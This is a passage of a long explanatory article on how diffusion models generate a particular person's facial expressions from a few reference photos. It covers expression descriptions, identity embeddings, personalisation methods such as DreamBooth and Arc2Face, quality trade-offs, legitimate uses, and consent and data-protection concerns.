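# Generating a person's facial expressions from a few photos: methods, misuse, consent and data protection

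## What is expression synthesis from a few photos, and who uses it?

Expression synthesis means making pictures of a specific person with an expression that the user chooses. An image-generating model takes the face from one or more real photos of the person (the reference photos) and the expression from a word, a list of numbers or a picture of another face. Until a few years ago this was work for film studios and research labs, but it now runs on phones, often for harmless edits such as opening a friend's eyes in a group photo.

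Suppose someone has three photos of themselves with a neutral expression (a passport picture, a work badge and a selfie) and wants three new ones in which they smile, look surprised and look angry. The old photos clearly show the shape of the nose and the colour of the eyes, but not the teeth or the crease that may appear in the left cheek when the person laughs. The model can only fill in those details from other faces in its training data. The result is a plausible smile on the right face, but not quite the person's own, and a close friend might notice the difference.

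*Gen-AFFECT* (Yu, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) is a research system that generates avatars of a person from a single photo. It also takes a list of expression words, chosen from a dictionary of 135, and returns one picture per word. The model shares information between the pictures as it makes them, which helps the face and clothes match across the set.

### Synthesis, editing and reenactment

Generating a person's expression from three photos is a case of image synthesis. The model takes the reference photos and the wanted expression, often with a text prompt for the setting, and generates a new picture with its own pose, lighting and background.

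Expression editing is a narrower task that changes only the expression in an existing photo. Someone might use it to add a smile to a badge photo they otherwise like. *FED-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this task, rates it as harder than general image editing because the face has to change precisely while identity and background stay fixed. A smile also raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, so repainting the mouth alone looks wrong.

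Reenactment takes a "source" face and a "driving" face, and generates the source person with the pose and expression of the driving face. The driving face usually comes from a video, and in most systems it can belong to a different person. Users can therefore record themselves making the expression they want, or find a clip of someone else making it, without having to describe it.

In practice, synthesis, editing and reenactment overlap. *ID-Consistent, Precise Expression Generation with Blendshape-Guided Diffusion* (Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou, 2025) describes a generator that does synthesis by default and editing when the user turns on an extra module that reads the original photo. Reenactment can also be used for synthesis. In *PicturePerfect*, Dhingra, Savani and colleagues (2026) at the chip company Qualcomm animated each of 25,000 neutral faces 20 times, each time with a clip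 picked at random from 200 driving videos ("stick your tongue out", "make a sad face"). They kept the last frame of each animation, which gave them half a million still images.

### One half-smile, described four ways

Synthesis and editing both require a way to specify which expression the model should make. Researchers use four methods, which differ a good deal in what they preserve. An example expression is a half-smile in which the lips are closed, the left corner of the mouth is slightly higher than the right, and the eyes haven't moved.

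The simplest way to describe an expression is by emotion category. A one-sided smile would probably be "happy", but it could also be "contempt", since a one-sided lift of the mouth is the textbook sign of contempt. Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou include contempt among the eight categories in their tests. Categories are easy to understand but poor at capturing subtle variations, according to *CETalk* (2026), a paper on animated talking heads. Adding a strength setting helps somewhat. *PixelSmile* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers 12 categories with adjustable intensity, so a user can ask for a weak "happy" or a mixture of two expressions.

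Valence and arousal describe an expression with two numbers instead of a word. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to highly activated. If both scales run from −1 to 1, the half-smile might have a valence of 0.3 and an arousal of 0.1. *FIELDS* (2025), a paper on reading expressions from photos, points out that these numbers capture gradation, which plain category labels lack. The numbers also let a user move smoothly from one mood to the next. But they don't specify which parts of the face move, so the half-smile, with its raised left corner, could have the same two numbers as a faint smile on both sides of the mouth.

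Action units, by contrast, describe only the face. They come from the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It numbers the visible movements that facial muscles produce, without interpreting them as emotions. Our half-smile is action unit 12, the lip corner puller, on the left side only and at low intensity, written L12B. The final letter gives the intensity from A (minimal) to E (maximal), and C and D each cover a wider range of change than the other letters.

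*MagicFace* (Wei, Varanka and colleagues, 2025) is an editor built on these units. Its model takes the change in each unit rather than the final value. Zero leaves a unit as it is, and a negative number on unit 12 would flatten the half-smile. A user can therefore alter only the brows without first measuring the mouth exactly to keep it still, as final values would require. The drawback is that somebody has to know the code or have software that handles it.

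Blendshape parameters come from 3D animation. A 3D model of a face stores several expression shapes, and each parameter sets how far the face moves towards one of them. Apple's ARKit, a toolkit for iPhone apps, has 51 such shapes, according to *AU-Blendshape for Fine-grained Stylized 3D Facial Expression Manipulation* (2025). In ARKit, the half-smile is the left-smile shape at perhaps 0.3, with nearly everything else at zero. *GNM Head* (2026), another head model, has 20 named movements that an animator can mix, such as happy at 70% with surprise at 30%.

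Other face models have unnamed parameters. The Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou system uses 55 numbers from the FLAME model: 50 for expression, two for the eyelids and three for the jaw. These numbers are the most exact of the four descriptions and can capture an asymmetric half-smile in fine detail, but the two researchers concede that no one could type them in by hand. Instead, the user normally supplies a photo of somebody making the expression, and software extracts the numbers from it.

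### Diffusion models and identity embeddings

Most current systems draw the picture with a diffusion model. During training, software takes a real image and mixes in random noise, a little or a lot, and a neural network learns to work out what noise went in. He, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *SynFER*, write the mixing step as

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise and xₜ is the noisy result at step t. As t grows, αₜ falls from near 1 towards 0, so the image fades and the noise takes over. The network sees xₜ, the step number and a condition c, which is any extra information about the image, such as a caption. It outputs an estimate of ε, and training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the true noise.

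To make a new picture, the model reverses this process. It starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats. Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou use 25 such rounds, and Yu and colleagues use 50. Because the starting noise contains no picture to recover, the condition c determines much of the result. If c describes a face and a half-smile, the model produces that face half-smiling. Developers get those descriptions into an existing model by fine-tuning it (training it further on the person's photos) or by attaching a small trained module, called an adapter.

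The description of the face is usually an identity embedding. A face-recognition network such as ArcFace takes a cropped photo of a face and returns a vector of 512 numbers. Training pushes the vectors for photos of the same person to point in nearly the same direction, whatever the lighting, the age of the photo or the expression. Because the embedding identifies the person and ideally contains no information about their expression, a model can hold it fixed and vary the expression.

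The same embeddings are used to measure identity similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, v·w / (|v||w|), which equals 1 when they point the same way. Yu and colleagues train their model with a penalty of 1 minus the similarity between the reference photo and the generated face. A high score means that face-recognition software would match the two pictures, but not necessarily that someone who knows the person would.

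### From many images to one

Film studios were making expressive digital faces long before these tools existed, typically by scanning an actor in dozens of expressions and having artists finish the work. The research tools of the late 2010s mostly used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. They learned from large face collections, but unstable training and limited data held back their realism. In 2022 a Google team released DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a diffusion model on typically three to five images of one subject, according to the survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024). Some consumer apps still work from a small set of photos. *Photos AI Studio*, for example, has users upload 10 to 20 selfies, according to its App Store listing. One-photo methods followed in 2023. In a comparison in *PortraitBooth* (2023),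 DreamBooth could change expressions but did not preserve identity robustly, while Face0, a one-photo method, preserved identity but could not edit the expression. Later systems, including PortraitBooth, aimed to do both. In November 2025 Google added Nano Banana, the image editor of its Gemini assistant, to its Photos app, where users could type a request to change an expression (Marzan, *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos*, 2025). Two months later Google was offering typed and spoken edits in India, in seven languages, on any Android phone with 4 GB of memory and a reasonably recent operating system (Google, 2026). Smaller apps also edit expressions, such as the App Store's *Expression Editor*, which adjusts the brows, eyelids, smile and head angle in a selfie.

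### Legitimate uses

Group photos are the everyday case for changing expressions, because someone often blinks. The Best Take feature on Google's Pixel phones compares the faces captured in a burst of shots and blends the best expressions into a single frame, as Google explains in *Group photos that everyone can agree on*. Oppo, Huawei and OnePlus sell similar features. The finished picture combines real smiles into a moment that never happened, since the bride and groom, for example, may have smiled a second apart.

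Newer tools generate part of the face. In October 2026, Adobe added an Open Eyes feature to the mobile version of its photo editor Lightroom, which uses reference frames from the same shoot, according to Fstoppers' *Does Lightroom's Open Eyes Look Natural?* (2026). The feature runs on a Google model, Nano Banana 2, and each fix uses 20 to 40 of the user's credits, according to PHLEARN's *Lightroom Open Eyes* (2026). In Google Photos, the user can type "make Engel smile and open her eyes", and the app draws on other pictures of Engel in the user's library. It can also turn a smirk into a smile if the user has labelled the faces, according to Android Authority.

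Having a real picture of the wanted expression helps preserve the person's identity. Dhingra and colleagues trained a model to place a face from one photo into another photo of the same person. On real pairs, taken from two separate videos by the same volunteer, its results reached an identity similarity of 0.63. The best general reenactment system they tested, which had to get the person's identity mostly from the photo being repaired, reached 0.36. Someone with only neutral photos is closer to the second situation.

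Avatars are the next most familiar use. Yu and colleagues intend their model for games, virtual meetings and teaching. It can also draw the person as a cartoon if prompted, so users can make something like a personal sticker pack. Artists who draw invented characters also need to show one face in many moods. For them, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *ExpressEdit* a Photoshop plugin that changes a character's expression within three seconds on a single consumer graphics card. They say the big commercial editors leave noise and small pixel shifts across the whole image, which makes those editors awkward to use in professional work.

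Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou expect the largest effect in film. A story needs a character who looks the same across shots and a performance that someone can control, and a label like "sad" is much too imprecise for a director. Their system can copy rare, lopsided or barely visible expressions from a photo, so in principle a director could act out an expression and have it reproduced on the character's face. Their evidence comes from still images of faces, so using the system in film remains a proposal.

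Expression synthesis could also have a medical use in facial palsy, a weakness or paralysis of one side of the face that affects about 23 in every 100,000 people a year. Doctors grade its severity largely by eye. Software could help, but it needs training images, and patients' faces are sensitive data. *CFCPalsy* (Gao, Zhang and Xia, 2024) used two public collections, one covering 88 people and the other 60, nine of them healthy. Its diffusion model generates an image of the person in one photo with the palsied expression from another. On the team's own distance measure, its images were 22% closer to real patient photos than those of an earlier face generator. The team did not test whether a diagnostic system learns better from the generated images.

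He and colleagues tested synthetic faces as training data for software that recognises emotions. The usual training set, AffectNet, is a large collection of faces from the web with many poor images and wrong labels. They generated faces from text descriptions and action units, then had several recognition models vote on whether each face matched its label. A recogniser trained only on these synthetic faces, in the same number as AffectNet's own training set, classified 67.23% of AffectNet's test images correctly. Using five times as many raised this to 69.84%, a gain of under three points, so quantity alone won't improve accuracy much. Unlike the other uses, this one doesn't require the faces to belong to anyone in particular.

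The other uses depend on a photo of a specific person, and the technique works the same way whoever that is. In Google's example sentence, the user alters the face of Engel, who is presumably a friend who doesn't mind. Wei and colleagues present their editor's ability to work on arbitrary identities as a strength. Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou warn that people may use such tools to produce deceptive images. ArcFace turns a stranger's profile picture into 512 numbers just as it does the user's own selfie, and the numbers don't record whether the person in the picture agreed.

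## How does a model learn one person's face from a few photos?

An image generator can draw a famous person from the name alone because captions in its training data paired that name with pictures of the face. It hasn't learned most other people's names this way, so it needs reference photos to draw their faces. There are three ways to use the photos. Developers can train the model further on them, which stores the face in the model's weights. They can convert a photo into an identity embedding and feed that to the model without changing its weights. Or a user can give the photos to a general image editor with a typed request.

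### Training the model on the person

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes a model on a handful of photos of one subject, all with the same caption. For a dog the caption is "a V dog", and for a person it would be "a V person", where V stands for a rare word. After training, the rare word refers to that subject, so a user can ask for "a V dog" in the snow or on a beach.

The word has to be rare because training would first have to undo the existing meaning of an ordinary word such as "special". A random string such as "xxy5syt00" has a similar problem, because the software that reads the prompt may split it into single letters, which the model also has strong associations with. Ruiz and colleagues therefore pick short, rarely used entries from the model's own vocabulary.

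The ordinary noun after the rare word matters just as much. It connects the new subject to what the model has learned about dogs or people in general, including how they look from other angles. Ruiz and colleagues tested the noun's effect on five subjects using DINO, a score that works like identity similarity but uses a general vision network instead of a face-recognition one. The generated pictures scored 0.744 against the real photos with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong noun and 0.303 with none. When the team labelled a backpack a "can", some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical.

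Training works as it does for any diffusion model, but with so few photos it can go wrong in two ways. The model may start drawing the new subject whenever the prompt says "dog", even without the rare word. *The Big Data Myth* (2023) points out that a model could similarly learn one person and lose its general concept of a person. The model may also keep repeating the poses and camera angles of the photos, which is a problem for anyone who wants an expression that none of the photos show.

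Ruiz and colleagues counter both problems with a prior-preservation term. Before training starts, the unmodified model generates a stock of pictures of "a dog" or "a person", and the training then uses these alongside the real photos. Leaving out a weight that depends on the noise level, the loss is

‖x̂(xₜ, c) − x‖² + λ · ‖x̂(x′ₜ, c′) − x′‖²

Here x is a real photo of the subject, xₜ is the same photo with noise added, c is the caption with the rare word, and x̂ is the network's estimate of the clean picture. (Estimating the clean picture is equivalent to estimating the noise, since each can be calculated from the other.) The second half of the formula is the same error for a picture x′ from the stock, with the plain caption c′, and λ sets how much weight it gets. The first half teaches the network to link the rare word to the subject, while the second keeps the ordinary noun's meaning from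 changing.

The team fine-tuned a model on 15 subjects with and without the term, then measured how closely random members of the class resembled the trained subject. The term lowered that similarity from 0.664 to 0.493, so other dogs looked less like the trained dog. It also slightly reduced the likeness of the subject itself, from 0.712 to 0.684.

None of the 30 subjects in the DreamBooth tests was a person. Ruiz and colleagues generated new expressions for a dog, ranging from negative to positive and from calm to excited, and the dog kept the lopsided white streak on its face in every picture. This is encouraging for human faces, though people notice far smaller errors in a face they know than in a dog's.

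DreamBooth gets its best likeness by retraining every layer, which produces a complete modified model for each subject. Textual Inversion, a method from the same year, leaves the model unchanged and trains only the list of numbers that represents the new word. When Ruiz and colleagues asked 72 people which method reproduced the subject better, they chose DreamBooth in 68% of comparisons and Textual Inversion in 22%, and were undecided in the rest.

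A technique called LoRA falls between these two. *LoRA* (2021) introduced it for language models, where it cut the number of trained values by up to 10,000 times and the memory needed to about a third. The weights of one layer form a large grid of numbers, W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + s · B · A

The number s scales the addition. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which makes a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 4 and A is 4 by 1,000, training adjusts only 8,000. This can work because adapting a model to a narrow task seems to need a fairly simple change to its weights. *DreamTuner* (2023) reports that LoRA also works for DreamBooth-style training on images.

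*DreamTuner* needs only one reference image. It replaces the background with plain white so that training focuses on the subject. It also uses comparison images that closely resemble the reference, so the model has to learn the small details that distinguish the subject from similar ones.

*DiffusionRig* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits training into two stages. The first stage teaches a model about faces in general from 70,000 photos. Software fits a rough 3D head to each photo and renders it as a crude computer-graphics image, and the model learns to turn these renderings into realistic photos. After this stage, the model can produce a believable face with the right pose, lighting and expression, but of the wrong person, because the renderings are too coarse to capture identity.

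The second stage trains the same model on about 20 photos of one person. A user can then change the numbers that set the 3D head's expression and render it again to get a realistic picture of that person with the new expression. This stage uses less than 0.2% as many training examples as the first, so the model learns most of how to depict a smile from other people's faces.

*FaceExpr* (2026) also trains on the individual but is designed for changing expressions. It aligns the features that describe identity with those that describe expression, concentrating on key points of the face. It also gives the model dedicated embeddings for expression words, since a word such as "surprised" can mean several things. The method adds a loss that ties identity and expression together and keeps DreamBooth's prior-preservation term. *FaceExpr* reports better results than both earlier personal training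 methods and methods that rely on external embeddings, which it describes as computationally heavy and often harmful to the likeness.

### Turning one photo into an identity embedding

Personal training has to be repeated for every new face. The alternative is to train a model once on a very large number of people, after which a new face needs no further training. *Arc2Face* (Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues, 2024) is an example.

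The ArcFace network first turns a cropped photo into its 512 numbers. The generator has a fixed prompt, "photo of a person", with a placeholder word before "person". Normally the text encoder, the part of an image generator that reads the prompt, represents each word as a list of 768 numbers. Arc2Face replaces the placeholder's list with the 512 face numbers, adding zeros to bring the total to 768. The encoder then processes the face as though it were a word. DreamBooth needs minutes of training to learn what its new word should mean, whereas Arc2Face computes the equivalent directly from the photo.

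Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues adapted the encoder and the image generator to this arrangement using about 21 million photos of a million people from WebFace42M, part of the WebFace260M face-recognition benchmark. The originals were only 112 pixels square, so the team enlarged them fourfold with a network that restores blurry faces. That network estimated some of the skin detail in the training photos.

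The size and make-up of the training set strongly affect how well a model preserves a person's identity. In an earlier experiment, the team trained three smaller models: one on 70,000 photos with a single photo per person, one on 4 million photos of about 200,000 people, and one on all 42 million. The first preserved identity poorly, while the other two did much better. Photos of the same person have nearly the same embedding, so a model trained on many photos of each person can learn which parts of a picture may change while the embedding barely changes. This lets it produce a new expression for someone from a single photo.

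To test the model, the team generated pictures of 500 faces that weren't in the training data. On average, the pictures had an identity similarity of 0.74 to the input face but only 0.37 to the nearest training photo, so the model wasn't just returning faces it had memorised. The test had two weaknesses. The 500 input faces were computer-generated, and ArcFace both supplied the embedding and scored the output, which favours the method. But the systems compared in much the same way when the team used 400 real faces and scored the output with a different recognition network.

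Arc2Face cannot follow a text prompt because its encoder now takes only faces as input. IP-Adapter and InstantID, two other systems of the period, kept the text prompt and added a module to feed in the face. Users can ask for a setting or a style, but the text can conflict with the face. Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues give the example of requesting a "Viking" with the embedding of a Chinese person. InstantID came second to Arc2Face at preserving identity, but it copies the positions of facial landmarks from the reference photo, and its pictures varied much less in expression.

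In later work, *Arc2Avatar* (2025) uses Arc2Face to make a 3D head from a single photo, and Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou add their expression adapter to a face model of this kind.

### Giving the photos to a general editor

Most people who change an expression today upload a photo to a general image editor and type what they want, without training a model or handling an embedding. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a small tool that sends OpenAI's model a sentence and one or more reference images. His example adds a cartoon raccoon to a chart, but sending a portrait and the words "make her laugh" would take the same steps.

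Many such editors cut each reference photo into small patches and convert them into tokens, the units of data that the model processes. The model can use any of these tokens as it draws the new picture, and each additional photo adds more of them. *Keep The Essentials* (2026) tested scenes with two to six reference images each and found that the identity of objects was preserved well when the model kept only 10% of the reference tokens. The result may not hold as well for faces, since a likeness can depend on a small patch around the eyes.

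A photo contains much more information than an embedding. The model can copy a mole, a hairline or a chipped tooth directly from the pixels, while a list of 512 numbers may leave out such details. But nothing in the request indicates which features belong to the person and which belong only to that picture. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) tested the editor FLUX Kontext on 20 faces and found that the identity often drifted between the input and the edited output, especially after large changes such as adding a beard. It attributes this to the lack of an explicit identity embedding. The paper proposes a competing method, so the comparison isn't neutral, but a broader survey had similar findings.

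The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) covers a benchmark of 613 edits in which something bends or moves, as a face does when it smiles. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed instructions well but struggled to preserve identity. The editor SeedEdit kept the picture more consistent but followed instructions less exactly. In later human evaluations, the commercial models were still better at following instructions, while open models often matched or beat them on consistency.

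According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the September model preserves the subjects of reference photos better than before. OpenAI promises that the November release, 2.6, will keep characters consistent from one edit to the next.

### What one, five and twenty photos add

Suppose the model at first has only the passport picture from the earlier example, which shows the face from the front, in one light, with the mouth closed. The model has to invent the profile, the teeth and the laugh. It also can't separate lasting features from temporary ones, so a shadow beside the nose may become a permanent crease. Even an identity embedding picks up traces of the expression and appearance in the photo. Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues found that averaging the embeddings of several photos filters some of this out and may slightly improve the likeness.

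About five photos give the model more angles and more kinds of light. Ruiz and colleagues measured the gain by training on one to five pictures each of a corgi and a backpack:

| Photos used | Corgi (DINO) | Backpack (DINO) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.494 |
| 2 | 0.851 | 0.515 |
| 3 | 0.871 | 0.596 |
| 4 | 0.876 | 0.604 |
| 5 | 0.864 | 0.597 |

Both scores peak at four photos and barely change after three. The corgi scores well with a single photo because the model had already learned what corgis generally look like. The backpack was unusual, so the model had to learn more from the photos. Human faces are among the most common things in training data, which suggests that the first photo of a person also provides much of what the model needs. But this test covered only two subjects and used a score that correlates weakly with human judgement (0.32), so it is weak evidence of how many photos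 would satisfy a friend.

In the same study, a model given four frontal photos of a cat with complex fur drew the cat from behind, above and below. The fur looked consistent with the photos, but the model guessed the pattern on the back from other cats. Similarly, a model that generates a profile from frontal portraits guesses the shape of the nose from other people's noses.

Ding and colleagues trained their system on sets of 1, 5, 10 and 20 photos of one person, who wasn't a celebrity. The smaller sets gave worse and sometimes blurry results that were harder to adjust, while 20 photos captured details such as the person's wrinkles. A larger set also helps to correct errors in the 3D head shape. The software that fits the head can get its shape wrong when a pose or expression is extreme, so the team averages the shape over all the photos.

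What the photos show matters at least as much as how many there are. If the person's mouth is closed in all twenty selfies, the model will invent the teeth, just as it would from one. A single photo of the person laughing shows the teeth, the cheek crease and which side of the mouth rises first. Similarly, Dhingra and colleagues found that their system kept the likeness much better when it had a real picture of the person with the wanted expression. But one laugh gives the model little information about how the same person smirks or looks disgusted, so it relies on other faces for those expressions.

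Smiling photos help some methods more than others. An identity embedding leaves out most of what is personal about a smile, so averaging 20 embeddings gives a steadier identity but hardly any information about the smile. Training on the photos can store the smile in the model's weights, and a general image editor can copy it from a photo. This is the main reason to train a model, or to upload a photo in which the person is already smiling, when they want their own smile and not just a plausible one.

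### Time, hardware and quality

The A100 and V100 in the table below are graphics processors for data centres, from 2020 and 2017 respectively.

| Method | Photos | Work for each new person | Measured likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth (2022) | 3–5 | About 5 minutes on one A100 | DINO 0.668, against 0.774 between real photos; objects and pets only |
| DiffusionRig (2023) | About 20 | Under 30 minutes on one V100 | Raters accepted 82–87% of expression edits as real photos of the person; two celebrities |
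| Arc2Face (2024) | 1 | No training | Identity similarity 0.74; computer-generated input faces |
| General editors (2026) | 1 or more | No training | Depends on the editor; identity can drift after large edits |

The last column mixes different measures, so it can't be used to rank the methods. Automatic checks can also miss differences that people see. A face-recognition test accepted every expression edit by both DiffusionRig and MyStyle, an older system. Human raters accepted 87% of DiffusionRig's edits of Barack Obama and 82% of its edits of Taylor Swift, compared with 79% and 65% for MyStyle. Ding and colleagues note that a system that changed nothing would get a perfect score on the automatic test.

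Learning each new face takes little computing because the model has already been through much heavier general training. Ding and colleagues needed about 15 hours on eight A100s for this general stage, and Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues also used eight A100s for Arc2Face. A company can do this training once and spread the cost over all its users. OpenAI reports in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that the fastest setting returns an image in as little as six seconds at low quality. It also counts 4 billion images of all kinds a week across its products.

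### What stays behind

Personal training produces a file that lets anyone who has it generate new images of the person without more photos. Ding and colleagues trained personal models of Obama, Joe Biden, Swift and Kamala Harris, then swapped the models while keeping the input picture the same. The face in the output changed with the model, so the identity was in the weights. Full DreamBooth training produces a complete image generator, while LoRA produces a small add-on that works with any copy of the original model and that people can share like any other file. Websites such as Civitai and Hugging Face host a growing number of LoRA modules for various purposes, according to *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025). Deleting the photos doesn't remove the face from a file trained on them, which matters for the file's legal status under data-protection rules.

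An identity embedding of 512 numbers takes up about two kilobytes at the usual precision, roughly as much as a page of typed text. Arc2Face can generate any number of new pictures of a person from that embedding alone, and researchers had reconstructed faces from recognition embeddings before it. A database of ArcFace embeddings, perhaps collected only to unlock doors, could therefore be used to generate pictures of the people in it, provided the generator matches the network that produced the embeddings. Deleting an embedding achieves little while the photo still exists, because the network can quickly compute it again.

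A general editor doesn't need to create a file for each person. The uploaded photos and generated pictures remain on the user's device, and on the company's servers until the company deletes them. Any of these pictures can be the reference photo for another request.

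## How does a model change the expression and keep the person?

When someone laughs, their cheeks rise, their eyes narrow and lines appear beside their mouth. Their friends also recognise them by their cheeks, eyes and mouth, so hardly any part of the face in a photo shows only the person or only the expression. The central difficulty for a model is separating the two so that it can change the expression and keep the person.

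*EmojiDiff* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how controlling a face's expression and preserving its identity interfere with each other. If the model uses a detailed description of the expression, such as a photo of someone else making it, that person's jawline and skin can appear in the result. The researchers call this "ID leakage". A coarse description carries less of the other person, but it still moves the features that make a face recognisable. Identity control can also make the expression more neutral.

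Some of the likeness lost when a model changes an expression comes from the expression itself. In *Barycentric Guidance*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) took unedited footage of 48 actors performing basic emotions at three strengths and compared each emotional frame with the same actor's neutral one. Identity similarity fell steadily as the expressions got stronger. A model whose output still scores close to 1 after a request for strong fear has therefore probably changed the face very little.

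The available training pictures make the problem worse, because real photos rarely show two people with exactly the same expression. Developers therefore mostly train on one person at a time, giving the model some information taken from a picture and having it reproduce that picture. If any of that information still shows the face, the model can copy it. Copying works in training, where everything comes from one person, but fails when the expression comes from someone else. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a visual-effects method that puts a new person's face on an actor's performance, traces this leakage to any input taken from the actor's picture, including the one that should supply only the lighting.

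### Labels, muscle movements and landmarks

The generative adversarial networks of the late 2010s had no large pretrained image model to build on, so they had to learn faces and expressions together. Early ones needed a separate generator for each change from one expression to another, so eight expressions required 56 generators. *StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) replaced these with a single generator that takes a photo and a label such as "angry".

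They trained it with three kinds of pressure. One network judged whether the result looked like a real photo, and it also had to recognise the requested label in it. Neither check stops the generator from drawing a convincing angry stranger, so the third sends the picture back:

‖x − G(G(x, c), c′)‖₁

Here x is the photo, c the new label and c′ the original one. The generator G makes the face angry, then turns the angry face back to its original expression, and the formula adds up the pixel differences between the result and the starting photo. Choi and colleagues gave this term ten times the weight of the others. The check is indirect, because it compares the restored photo with the original and doesn't measure whether the angry face in between resembles the person. The expressions came from 67 people posing in a lab, and a user could choose only from the eight they posed.

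*GANimation* (Pumarola, Agudo and colleagues, 2018) replaced the label with a list of action units, each with a strength from 0 to 1. Fear, for example, usually combines seven units, including raised brows, raised upper eyelids and a dropped jaw. A user can set each unit separately, which allows far more than eight expressions. Researchers have observed over 7,000 combinations of action units on real faces.

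Their generator also has a direct way to leave parts of the photo alone. It produces new colours C for the whole picture and a mask A with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and combines them with the input photo I:

output = (1 − A) · C + A · I

Where the mask A is 1, the original pixel is kept, and where it is 0, the new colour replaces it. Hair, glasses and background can therefore stay as they were. But the mask tends to drift to 1 everywhere, which just reproduces the input photo, so Pumarola and colleagues had to add a penalty on large mask values. The newer systems below have a similar problem, because they too can preserve the person by changing nothing.

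*Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models* (Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues, 2019) represents an expression as a line drawing that connects face landmarks, which are points along the brows, eyes, nose, lips and jaw. One network converts a few photos of a person into a list of numbers, averaged across the photos, and another generates a photo from those numbers and a line drawing. The team first trained both networks on videos of many speakers. For a new person, the output looked realistic but often not enough like them, and further training on that person's few photos usually corrected this.

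The line drawing can also come from another person's face, which Zakharov and colleagues call puppeteering. But the landmarks are positions on that person's head, so a long chin carries over along with the expression.

### A second branch for the expression

Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou avoid the long chin by describing the expression with numbers from a 3D face model. The model, FLAME, keeps face shape and expression in separate parameters, and they use only the expression parameters. The software SMIRK extracts these from an example photo as 55 values covering the expression, eyelids and jaw.

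They add this list to Arc2Face, the model that draws a person from an identity embedding. A diffusion model takes in such conditions through attention layers. At each layer, every patch of the unfinished picture produces a list of numbers called a query. Each piece of the condition produces a key and a value. The layer compares the patch's query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1 (a step called softmax), and gives the patch a mix of the values in those proportions. In the original Arc2Face, all the keys and values come from the identity. The new system adds a second set that comes from the 55 numbers:

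S = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d) · V + softmax(Q · K_expᵀ / √d) · V_exp

Both halves use the same queries, Q. K and V are the identity keys and values, K_exp and V_exp are the expression keys and values, and d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d stops the softmax from giving nearly all the weight to one match. For a patch at the corner of the mouth, the left half might carry information about the person's thin lips, and the right half might carry the corner's raised position. The layer sums the two halves.

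Before this, a small network turns the 55 numbers into four lists of 768 numbers, the format the attention layers require for their conditions. The researchers train only this network and the layers that produce K_exp and V_exp. Arc2Face's weights stay frozen, so training on expressions can't damage its existing ability to reproduce a person's likeness.

Adding an expression branch can change a person's appearance even when the identity branch is frozen, because the model sums the two branches' outputs. Jiang and colleagues found this with *EmojiDiff*, a similar system in which stronger expression control changed glasses, hair and skin texture. They then trained the model further by having it draw the same person with and without expression control. One penalty grows as the two versions differ more in identity, and another as the expression moves away from what the model drew before this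 further training. *Gen-AFFECT*, by Yu and colleagues, looks up a photo of another person for the requested expression word, extracts an expression embedding from it, and fuses this with the identity embedding before attention. One setting then controls the strength of both, whereas the separate branches of *EmojiDiff* let a user strengthen the expression alone.

Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou trained their branch on about 770,000 pictures. Most came from AffectNet, and 250,000 were video frames from FEED, a collection in which actors make extreme faces. They extracted the identity embedding and the 55 numbers from each picture, and trained the model to redraw the picture from them. Using the same picture as source and target is fairly safe here, because neither the embedding nor the numbers contain pixels to copy. The variety of expressions mattered, since a version trained only on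 70,000 high-quality portraits, most with ordinary expressions, failed on subtle or odd ones.

### Keeping the background

The system described so far invents the hair, clothes and background each time. To edit an existing photo, Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou add a "Reference Adapter". A frozen copy of the drawing network processes the photo, and at each layer the main network can take features from the copy as well as from its own unfinished picture. This gives it access to details of the original, such as the wall behind the person and the collar of the shirt. The photo also shows the old expression, which conflicts with the requested one, so they train a LoRA to resolve the conflict.

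Training at this stage requires two different pictures of the same person. If one photo were both the reference and the target, the model would learn to copy the reference, down to a raised lip corner, and ignore the 55 numbers. The researchers therefore pick two random frames from the same two-second clip. The first frame supplies the identity and background. The second supplies the 55 numbers and is also the picture the model has to produce. Clothes and lighting are usually the same in both frames, so the model can correctly copy them from the first, but it can get the shape of the mouth in the second frame only from the 55 numbers.

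The two researchers report that the adapter still tends to copy the old face, and that it sometimes misses an expression which the system gets right without it. To counter this, they lower the strength of the LoRA, which they normally set at 0.8. The expression then follows the request better, but the pose or background shifts slightly. One possible cause of the copying is that many of the frames come from videos of people talking. Their expressions often change only slightly in two seconds, so copying the old face is nearly right for many of the pairs.

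### A slider between neutral and happy

The user of the blendshape system has to find a photo of the wanted expression. *PixelSmile*, by Hua and colleagues, works from words, and starts from a general image editor (Qwen-Image-Edit) to which the team adds a LoRA. The editor's text encoder turns a prompt into an embedding. *PixelSmile* encodes a prompt for a neutral face and a prompt for the target expression, and then mixes them:

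e(α) = e_neutral + α · (e_target − e_neutral)

The user sets α like a slider. Real embeddings are much longer, but if they had only two numbers, with e_neutral = (2, 1) and e_target = (4, 5) for "happy", the difference would be (2, 4).

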